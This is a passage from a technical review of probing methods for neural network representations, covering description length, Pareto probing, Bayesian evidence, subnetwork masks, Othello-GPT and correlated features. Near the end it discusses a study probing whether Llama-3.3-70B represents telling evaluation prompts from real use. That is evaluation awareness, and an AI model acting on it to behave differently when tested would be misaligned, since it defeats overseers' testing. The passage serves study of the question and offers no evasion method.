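The number of bits needed to encode a weight in the variational code depends on the prior. In the earlier example, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 took 3.3 bits under a prior with standard deviation 1. Under a prior with standard deviation 10, it takes 5.9 bits. Multiplying every number in the representation by ten has the same effect, because the probe then needs a weight of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which also takes 5.9 bits under the original prior. This rescaling changes neither the information in the vectors nor the best accuracy of a linear probe. Some priors are less sensitive to scale, and Blier and Ollivier got similar results on images with several Gaussian priors. A simple precaution is to rescale each representation to zero mean and unit variance, as Whitney and colleagues did in an experiment on MNIST.

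The online code length depends on the block schedule. If the blocks in the 16-label example ended only at 8 and 16, the first eight labels would take 8 bits for either representation. The totals would be 8.6 and 10.6 bits instead of 4.2 and 9.5, and most of the difference between A and B would disappear. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data. A probe trained on half of the labels encodes the other half, and the early blocks are small enough for fast learning to shorten the code. On the smallest of their seven tasks, with 6,851 training examples, the first block contains only about seven examples.

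Description length also depends on how well the probe learns from few examples, because early losses stay in the total. Blier and Ollivier describe an image classifier whose loss per label fell below the uniform code's after 1,000 examples, but whose total code length stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000 because of its early, overconfident mistakes. They shortened the code by letting the sender and receiver switch between models, so that a simpler one could encode the first blocks. A researcher who uses one large probe throughout may penalise a representation for that probe's behaviour on tiny datasets.

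*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the related point that the online length depends on the learning algorithm but contains no explicit penalty for a complex model. A large probe increases this length only if it predicts new labels badly. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also depend on the algorithm, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work.

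### Later uses

In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) applied the online code to small transformers trained to inflect words in seven languages, to test whether they represent features of speech sounds, such as voicing. Their score is the uniform code length divided by the online code length, so 1 means no compression. When they shuffled the labels, every score was below 1, as expected when a probe makes confident guesses about random labels.

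Astrach and Pinter call the score "strictly relative", meaning that a higher value indicates a stronger regularity but no particular value shows that the network has learned the feature. Some of their choices make the score hard to interpret as a number of bits. They gave rarer labels more weight in the loss, so the loss is not the length of a message. They also tripled the data by oversampling. If copies of one example fall into different blocks, the probe has already trained on some of the labels it has to predict.

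*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a time-series study, updates its probe on each new batch together with a sample of older ones, instead of retraining it on everything so far. This saves memory, but the resulting description lengths are not directly comparable with those from full retraining. The study also keeps a control task, and requires a good probe to compress the real labels but not the control labels.

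*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also repeat Blier and Ollivier's finding that variational codes are often much longer than online ones. Neither code measures whether the network uses the property, so the Chronos study adds a separate causal test. Astrach and Pinter's results suggest the same caution. They also trained transformers only to copy words, which requires no inflection, and the features of individual sounds were about as compressible from those networks' vectors as from the inflecting networks' vectors, or more so.

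## Is there a principled way to choose the probe?

Description length accounts for a probe's size, but Voita and Titov still computed it for probe designs they had chosen in advance. Other researchers have tried to avoid that choice by comparing many probes at once, selecting a probe with a statistical criterion, building the probe from the network's own weights, or training no probe at all. Each method still depends on another choice, such as a complexity measure or a parser, and that choice can also change the result.

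### Accuracy plotted against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues against judging a probe by accuracy or simplicity alone. When probe complexity is unlimited, the best probe's score mostly reflects what the sentence contains. Very simple probes can use little more than a word's identity, so they favour vectors that only identify the word.

They instead train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and all such probes form the Pareto frontier. They summarise each frontier in one number, its Pareto hypervolume, which here is the area under the frontier up to a maximum complexity.

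The choice of maximum complexity can determine which representation scores higher. In an invented example, representation A allows 60% accuracy at complexity 1 and 90% at complexity 5, while representation B allows 80% at complexity 1 and never does better. If the maximum is 10, the areas are 0.6 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.9 for A and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 for B, so B scores higher. If the maximum is 20, the areas are 15.9 for A and 15.2 for B, so A scores higher. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

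For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight table or by its nuclear norm. Both depend on the table's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A table with singular values of 3, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 and norm 3.2, while a table whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has rank 1 and norm 10, so which probe counts as simpler can depend on the measure.

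One way to measure the complexity of a perceptron probe is to shuffle the labels among all the training tokens, retrain the probe, and record its accuracy on those tokens, which shows how well it memorises. A control task instead gives each word type one random label and tests the probe on held-out text.

The table shows hypervolumes for multilingual BERT and fastText, with BERT first in each pair.

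| Task and complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Part of speech, rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Part of speech, shuffled labels | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
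| Dependency label, shuffled labels | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
| Full parsing, shuffled labels | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

In part-of-speech probing, which representation does best in several languages depends on how complexity is measured. In Basque and Finnish, fastText leads when the measure is nuclear norm, and BERT leads when it is rank. In Marathi, BERT leads on both of those measures, but fastText leads when complexity is measured by how well the probe memorises shuffled labels.

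Some of the measures also favour particular representations. The nuclear norm, like the length of the variational code, depends on the scale of the vectors. It also leaves out the one-hot vectors, which are trained together with the probe. This omission may help explain why one-hot vectors did best with the simplest probes, a result that Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the importance of word identity. Under the shuffled-label measure, a probe on fastText must give every token of a word the same label, so it can't memorise the tokens' different labels. The same perceptron therefore tends to count as simpler on fastText than on BERT.

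### The case for harder auxiliary tasks

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from such results that the usual auxiliary tasks are too easy to show what contextual networks add. A look-up table that gives each word its most common label in the training data scores 83% to 87% on part-of-speech tagging in four of the five languages, and 72% in Marathi. A similar table for dependency labels scores 58% to 68%.

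They propose full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence. Their probe passes each word's vector through perceptrons and scores every pair of words, but it has no recurrent layer of its own to gather context. On this task, BERT's advantage over fastText grows to between 0.10 and 0.17 in Basque, English and Finnish. It remains small in Turkish, and fastText is slightly ahead in Marathi.

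The look-up results are good evidence that context can help only a little in predicting parts of speech. However, a small difference on an easy task can be accurate, so a researcher who rejects tasks because BERT does not do best on them is assuming what the probe was meant to test.

### Choosing a probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, accept the result that Pimentel and colleagues found suspicious. They hold that probing should measure how much a representation helps a model learn a task. They treat the representation and the probe as one model, whose inductive bias is its tendency to favor some solutions over others before it is trained on any data.

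Their measure is the Bayesian evidence. If π stands for all the labels in the dataset, h for the representations and P for a probe design with a prior over its weights θ, the evidence is

p(π | h, P) = ∫ p(π | h, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the probe would produce exactly these labels with weights drawn at random from the prior. It is low if the probe is too simple, because few settings of its weights fit the labels. It is also low if the probe is too flexible, because the probability is spread over many other labellings.

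An example with two bits, u and v, shows both effects. Suppose a dataset contains each of their four combinations once. One family of probes has six equally likely rules: always 0, always 1, u, not u, v and not v. A second family contains the 14 labellings that a linear boundary can produce, and a third contains all 16 possible labellings.

| Label | Evidence for 6 rules | Evidence for 14 linear rules | Evidence for all 16 rules |
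|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1/6 | 1/14 | 1/16 |
| Exclusive-or of u and v | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

The evidence is highest for the smallest family that contains the right rule. The negative logarithm of the evidence is also a description length. When the label is u, this length is 2.6, 3.8 and 4 bits for the three families.

For each representation, Immer and colleagues look for the probe with the highest evidence among linear probes and perceptrons with one or two hidden layers, with varying weight decay. Two representations can therefore get different probes, which Immer and colleagues consider fairer than using the same one for both. They approximate the evidence because calculating it exactly is impractical for neural probes.

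Immer and colleagues tested 28 tasks. FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish. BERT was better for grammatical case in the other languages and for dependency labels in all of them. Turkish builds words from strings of suffixes, and they suggest that fastText benefits because it builds its vectors from pieces of words. The language model T5 ranked first on the sentence-level tasks, but on two of them no representation did much better than random vectors.

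The selection procedure usually chose a non-linear probe for properties of words and word pairs. When trained to predict German parts of speech from BERT, a linear probe with too little weight decay overfitted, and its test loss was much higher than its training loss. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe its own penalty, the procedure pushed many weights to almost zero.

Immer and colleagues found that trained representations always had higher evidence than random ones, and they present this as a solution to the problem of untrained baselines scoring well. But their random representation drew a new vector for every token, so it contained no information, unlike Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders. Immer and colleagues' word-identity representation, which gives each word type a fixed random vector, is a better comparison, and it scored higher than the purely random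 one.

The evidence also depends on the priors the researcher allows, and it does not separate the network's contribution from the probe's. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that a single number measuring inductive bias can't distinguish between competing explanations of what produces the bias.

### Using the network's own weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) remove parts of the network instead of adding a perceptron to it. Their probe sets some of BERT's weights to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and passes the output to a small classification head. If the remaining subnetwork performs the auxiliary task, they take this as evidence that BERT already contained what the task requires.

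A mask value of 0 removes a weight and a value of 1 keeps it. Gradient descent can't search directly over such all-or-nothing choices, so during training each mask value is random and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a weight with adjustable parameter θ, the procedure draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β), Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1)),

where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply S moves towards either end. The stretching and clipping make Z exactly 0 when S is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when it is above about 0.92. Training adjusts θ to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the expected share of masks that are not zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which reuses the method, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

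Cao and colleagues compared this probe with a perceptron on BERT, on a copy with trained word embeddings but a random encoder, and on a copy with all its weights random. They measured part-of-speech tagging by accuracy, parsing by labelled attachment score (which requires both the right head and the right label), and named entity recognition by F1.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random encoder | All random |
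|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | Perceptron | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | Perceptron | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | Perceptron | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scores higher on the trained network in every task. The claim that it learns less by itself has weaker support. That claim is clearly true for named entities, but on parts of speech the subnetwork probe also scores slightly higher on both random networks.

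To compare complexity, Cao and colleagues count one bit per mask and between 1 and 32 bits per perceptron weight. One mask can cover a single weight, a neuron or a whole matrix. Even at one bit per perceptron weight, the subnetwork probe is more accurate at every level of complexity. The subnetwork probe still does well on parts of speech and parsing with only 72 bits, one for each of BERT's large matrices, while the perceptron's accuracy falls sharply at around 20,000 bits.

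The 72-bit figure excludes the classification head. For 17 parts of speech, a linear head on BERT's 768-number vectors has 13,056 weights, and the parsing head is more elaborate. Both probes use the same head, so the comparison is fair, but 72 bits understates how much the probe learned. Masking can also teach a network new tasks. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to tasks it had not been trained for. A successful subnetwork may therefore perform a computation that the full network does not.

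### Probes with few or no learned parameters

In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use BERT's training task, predicting hidden words, instead of training a probe. They hide word i and record BERT's vector at that position, then hide word j as well and record the vector at position i again. The distance between the two vectors measures how much word j affects the prediction of word i. They repeat this for every pair of words and use a standard parsing algorithm to turn the resulting table of distances into a dependency tree.

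The table shows the percentage of words attached to the correct head in two English treebanks. The first treebank contains only sentences of up to ten words. The right-chain baseline attaches every word to the next one.

| Method | Short sentences | General treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Eisner's algorithm, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Eisner's algorithm, change in the word's probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
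| Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, distance between vectors | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Right-chain baseline | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The low scores with random weights suggest that the parsing algorithm does not produce good trees by itself, but its assumptions still matter. Eisner's algorithm allows only trees whose links do not cross, which suits English. With the other algorithm or the other measure of impact, the method does worse than the right-chain baseline on the general treebank. Wu and colleagues also give the algorithm the root word of each sentence, although they do the same for the baselines. On the structure of whole documents, where they do not supply the root, the method scores at most 34.4%, compared with 41.5% for attaching every unit of text to the previous one.

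Wu and colleagues point out that BERT's own structure need not match the one linguists chose. For instance, their method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while in the treebank the head is "Sunday". They regard their scores as a lower bound on BERT's parsing ability. A low score is even harder to interpret than one from a trained probe, because their method doesn't adapt to the linguists' conventions.

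Zhou and Srikumar's *DirectProbe* studies where the labelled vectors lie instead of training one classifier on them. Each training vector starts as its own cluster. The method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex region containing its points) would overlap a cluster with another label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear boundary can separate any two labels.

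For 17 parts of speech, BERT and ELMo representations formed exactly 17 clusters. Those from RoBERTa-large formed 1,487, although a linear classifier labeled 99.97% of the training examples correctly. The number of clusters can greatly exaggerate a small departure from linear separability. Zhou and Srikumar suggest discarding tiny clusters as noise, but kept them in these experiments.

The distances between clusters are more informative. For parts of speech, 99% of the best classifier's errors confused two labels whose clusters were separated by a distance in the lowest third of the range, though 102 of the 136 pairs of labels fell in that third. Assigning each test vector to its nearest cluster also gave accuracies that correlated strongly with the best classifier's.

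The method keeps several of a linear probe's assumptions. It checks for overlap by testing whether a linear boundary separates two clusters, and it finds the distance between them by training a linear classifier. It also merges the closest pair first, which assumes that straight-line distance is meaningful, and a different order could produce different clusters. Scaling up every vector increases the distances, so comparisons between layers or networks require a common scale.

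### Linear or non-linear?

Because a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or itself, its success on such a property means that the network has already done the combining.

Linear probes also make it easier to trace where a property comes from. In a transformer, the vector at each layer is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Since w·(a + b) = w·a + w·b, a researcher can split a linear probe's score into each component's contribution. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give this as a reason for interest in linear representations.

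Saphra and Lopez, however, argue that there is little reason to expect information to be linearly separable, because most networks are not trained to make it so. Immer and colleagues' criterion selected non-linear probes, which supports this view.

If a perceptron succeeds where a linear probe fails, the network may store the property non-linearly, or it may store other properties linearly, which the perceptron then combines. Research on a network that plays the board game Othello shows that the second case is easy to mistake for the first.

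### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs in a line and flips them to the mover's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, not the state of the board, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

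Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict Othello moves, for whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights, where its lowest error was 26.7%, but a multilayer perceptron read the board almost perfectly. They concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, and a linear probe succeeded.

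| Study | Labels | Probe | Error at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Perceptron | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Perceptron | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4% |

The exclusive-or example explains the difference. An occupied square is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of two facts, whether the square is "mine" and whether white is to move, and a linear probe gets no usable information about colour from them. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would have an error rate of about 23.5%, close to what both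 studies found.

Pareto probing and Bayesian evidence would not have revealed this, because they vary the probe while keeping the labels fixed. With the labels black and white, they would have favoured a perceptron. That choice would have been correct for those labels, but it could have reinforced the impression that the network's representation was non-linear.

Garg later checked how much of the board a linear probe could predict from where each player had placed discs, without information about which discs had flipped. With the labels "black" and "white", this input gave 76.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 74.5% from the network's vectors. With "mine" and "yours", it gave 80.8%, compared with 98.6% from the vectors. The linear probe recovered the effects of flipping from the vectors only with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

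Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's directions to the network's vectors. To flip a disc, for example, they pushed the vectors in the "mine" direction. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. Editing through a non-linear probe gave 0.12. These results support the relative labels more directly than probe accuracy does, although in the second half of the game the network often computed the legal moves before the probe could read the full board.

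The pattern also appears in other networks. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess-playing language models succeeded with "mine" and "yours" but not with white and black. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the relative labels works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

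*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network stores the board in more than one way. A linear probe was 99.4% accurate, but after the directions it used were removed, a retrained probe was only 33% accurate. The paper treats this as proof that the representation is unique. However, always guessing a square's most common state would score more than 33% unless all three states were equally common, so the low score may be due to a poor probe. A linear probe would also miss any non-linear copy of the board.

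Even a nearly perfect linear probe can give an incomplete description. The usual probe learns separate directions for each board square, without relating "mine" on one square to "mine" on another. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats the square and its state as distinct concepts and looks for structure that the separate directions share.

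## Has the probe found the property or something correlated with it?

In the Othello experiments, the result depended on which labels the researchers chose. Even with the right labels, a probe may instead learn another feature of the data that predicts those labels almost as well. Limiting the probe's capacity doesn't prevent this, since the other feature may be just as easy to read. More examples from the same source don't help either, because they contain the same correlation.

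### A topic that predicts the label

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a language learner's proficiency. In this invented example, she collects equal numbers of essays by beginners and advanced students. In her corpus, 90% of the beginners write about their families and 90% of the advanced students write about climate policy. The model's vectors contain two numbers, each either 0 or 1. The first, t, gives the topic. The second, s, indicates proficiency and matches the student's true level 80% of the time in any corpus, whatever the topic.

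The topic shifts the odds between the two levels by a factor of 9, and s by a factor of 4. The best probe therefore goes by the topic when the topic and s indicate different levels, and it is right 90% of the time however many essays it trains on. In a second corpus, half the writers at each level write on each topic. The same probe is right 50% of the time there, while a probe that read only s would be right 80% of the time in both corpora.

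The measures in earlier sections would not reveal the problem. A linear probe with two weights can't memorise random labels, so its selectivity would be high. The topic also provides 0.53 bits of information about the level in the first corpus. That measurement is correct for the dataset, but the dataset represents the property imperfectly. Ravichander and colleagues made this point about the data for original tasks, and it applies to probing data too.

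The drop to 50% does not show that the model fails to represent proficiency, since s was in the vectors all along.

### Neighbouring words as a shortcut

In studies of grammar, researchers often give the probe one word's vector at a time. They reason that the probe then can't compute relations between words, so the network must already have done so. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested this by training a probe to identify a word's neighbors from its vector alone. The probe, a perceptron with 64 hidden units, was trained on 43,124 examples from an English treebank and had to choose among 8,282 words.

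| Word to identify | BERT, best layer | ELMo, first contextual layer | ELMo, context-free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

These figures may understate what a probe can use, because a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb.

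Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its auxiliary task purely from the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines are not enough to do so. Control tasks and random word vectors test only memorisation. Context-free vectors carry no information about neighbouring words, so contextual vectors would beat them even if the hypothesis were true. A network with random weights does preserve this information, but a trained network may outperform it just by storing the information in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

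The hypothesis offers another explanation for differences between layers. Earlier studies found that probes predict parts of speech best from lower layers and sentence structure best from middle ones. This order resembles the order of steps in older language-processing systems. In BERT, the next word is easiest to identify at layer 3 and words two positions away at layer 6. The layers could therefore differ mainly in how much context they store.

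Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that restricting the probe does not settle this question, because no theory shows that a given probe with given training data is too weak to learn the task by itself. They looked for such a lower limit in learning theory and found only rules of thumb, partly because nobody has defined where decoding ends and learning the task begins.

They also trained restricted probes to predict dependency labels from BERT's layer 6 and from its context-free layer. The context-free layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 overtook it only with more. This result is awkward because, if layer 6 encoded the structure more directly, its advantage should have been largest with few examples. The context-free probes seemed to learn the simplest relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun.

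Joining each of ELMo's context-free vectors to a copy of itself, to match the size of the contextual vectors, made them outperform the first contextual layer when the probe was trained on up to about 2,000 examples. The copy adds no information, so the gain must come from how the probe trains.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe learning a task and finding structure in the network's vectors. They argue that the words of a sentence largely determine its grammar, so a function that maps neighbouring words to the right label is doing grammatical analysis, whether the network or the probe computes it. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly agree, and accept that restricted probes can show only how easy a task is to learn from the vectors.

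If the question is what the network has learned, a better reply is that their experiment shows that information about neighbouring words is available in the vectors, but not that grammatical probes rely on it alone. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders produced the vectors that best identified neighbours, yet these were not the best for tagging. A defender of the hypothesis can say that trained vectors store the context more usefully, for example by giving similar neighbours similar codes. But the defender then concedes that the network has learned more about words than how to tell them apart.

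### Testing on a new source

A direct way to expose a correlate is to test the probe where the correlation may not hold. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) did this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, using 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, each labelled with one of five proficiency levels. They took vectors from seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained linear, ordinal and logistic regressions and two kinds of perceptron on every fifth layer. Their surface baseline was a set of decision trees that received only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

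They first tested the probes on a random 20% of the essays, then repeated the experiment with each corpus left out of training in turn. The scores are quadratic weighted kappas, which are 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and about 0 for chance agreement. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level.

| Predictor (probe scores averaged over layers) | Essays from the training corpora | Essays from a new corpus |
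|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| All probes and models | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Linear regression on Qwen3-8B | 0.531 | 0.248 |
| Perceptron classifier on Qwen3-8B | 0.694 | 0.406 |

On new corpora, the probes' average lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Linear regression, a simple probe, fell below the baseline on Qwen3-8B but was the best of the five probes on E5-Large, so neither simple nor complex probes were consistently better on new corpora.

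Of the 806 Italian essays, 804 were at the middle level (B1) or below, whereas 487 of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora were at that level or above. A probe can therefore rule out much of the scale by detecting a text's source, such as its language, without assessing the writing.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that current embeddings do not straightforwardly encode a proficiency common to all languages. Their results support only the narrower claim that these probes did not learn one. The models could still contain a signal like s in the invented example. Leaving out a corpus also tended to change the language, topics and grading method together. One Portuguese corpus took its labels from the level of the student's course, while an English one took them from judges who compared essays in pairs. Even a perfect measure of proficiency might therefore fail to match some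 of the labels.

Transfer can also succeed. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe to separate ordinary English sentences from damaged copies of them. They sampled 50,000 sentences from a treebank and old books, and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe's input was the vector at the sentence's last token. They chose the layer and weight penalty using held-out sentences from this artificial data, not the human-made test sets.

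On three English benchmarks, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the language model's own probabilities did. It was also usually better in six other languages, without further training. The next table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test language | English-trained probe | Model's average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
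| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The main exception was a Dutch test that required picking the grammatical sentence from a closely matched pair. On it, the probabilities did better than the probe for all four models tested.

Success on a new source rules out a correlate only if the new source doesn't share it. Damaged sentences tend to be less plausible as well as ungrammatical, and the same could be true of the ungrammatical sentences in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues therefore also used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, as in "The cook chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the cook". The probe was worse than the model's probabilities at telling these sentences apart, which suggests that it responds more to form than to plausibility. It may still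 be detecting odd word order more than grammar in general, and scores around 0.7 leave many errors unexplained.

### Comparing the probe with surface features

A surface baseline measures how well a classifier can do with features that require little or none of the network's computation. Its usefulness depends on how hard the researcher tries to make it succeed. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for a representation of whether a prompt is a test or a real user's request. They built their main probe from short questions about whether the model was being evaluated, paired with opposite answers, by taking the difference between the average vectors for the two answers. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's vector with this difference and averaged the results.

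They tested it on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, where the task is to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

The probe clearly used more than length or punctuation. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose its layer from 80 candidates by comparing their scores on this same test set, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high. Each of their surface baselines used only one feature, and a classifier trained on the prompts' words and layout could do much better than those baselines. They noticed that the prompts the probe flagged as tests often had more formatting. The probe also flagged some real users' mathematics questions, which resemble benchmark items. These results are at least as consistent with a probe that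 detects benchmark style as with one that detects the model's belief that it is being tested.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used a much stronger surface baseline to study contamination, where a model's training data include the benchmark questions meant to test it. A researcher can train a probe to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't. But in WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, so they also differ in topic and vocabulary.

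Braun's surface classifier combined averaged word embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length, and probabilities from an unrelated language model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was about 0.856 on WikiMIA. The classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, close to chance, on training and validation texts from the same source within the Pile, a large text collection. A high probe score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that the model remembers anything.

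Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's can be misleading, because the surface classifier also has to learn from limited data. In Braun's simulations, where there was no contamination, giving the surface classifier 1,200 features instead of 96 lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. A test based on the largest gap between the two scores then falsely detected contamination 99% of the time, up from 3%. The surface classifier needs to be tuned as carefully as the probe, because adding useless features to it makes the network look better.

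### Predicting the representation from several features

When several features are correlated, another approach is to reverse the prediction. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, train what they call an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the network's vectors from a list of known features. Conditional probing adds a baseline to the probe's input, whereas here the property and its rivals all compete to explain the representation. The score is the unexplained variance,

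UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

To measure what one set of features adds, they remove it, refit the regression and record how much UV rises.

For example, suppose every word has only one part of speech and the vectors encode only which word is present. An ordinary probe can then predict part of speech perfectly. Removing part of speech from the encoding probe doesn't change UV, because word identity supplies the same information, but removing word identity raises it.

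Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model, using audiobook recordings and their transcripts. The lexical features were 100-dimensional fastText vectors. The syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label, depth in the sentence's tree and position in the sentence. Removing the syntactic features raised UV in all the models, though removing the lexical features raised it more. They conclude that the representations contain syntax that the lexical features do not explain.

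The method also distinguishes how easily a probe can read a property from how much of the representation that property accounts for. An ordinary probe on the standard wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing the phonetic features raised UV more than removing speaker identity did, which is possible because a small part of a vector can be enough to identify a speaker.

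The encoding probe separates only the confounds on its list, and only as well as the chosen features represent them. FastText vectors are an imperfect substitute for word identity, since a linear classifier recovers part of speech from them only 62.8% of the time. Part-of-speech labels could therefore improve the prediction by supplying lexical information that the regression didn't get from fastText. The list also omits the identities of neighbouring words. A dependency label could help the regression by indicating which words are nearby, so the result does not test the context-only hypothesis.

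The number of features also matters. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than ranking different features. If two features carry the same information, removing either one leaves UV unchanged, even when the network depends heavily on that information. Removing both at once, as the study also did for some pairs, reveals the contribution of the information they share.

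### Matching the examples

A researcher can instead choose the probe's examples so that the correlated feature no longer predicts the label. Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets, by contrast, held a property constant in the data used to train the network.

Suppose the invented essay corpus has 1,000 essays at each level, but only 100 beginners wrote about climate policy and only 100 advanced students wrote about their families. Keeping 100 essays for each combination of level and topic leaves 400 of the 2,000. Topic then no longer predicts level, so the best probe has to use s, and it scores 80% in both corpora. Balancing the corpus this way discards four fifths of the essays and controls only for the correlate the researcher thought of.

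Random assignment also balances features that nobody has listed. Braun used models whose developers had inserted a random selection of questions from PIQA, a reasoning benchmark, into the training text 7 or 50 times. The remaining questions were the unseen set. The surface classifier's accuracy was 0.508 to 0.515, so the two sets were well matched.

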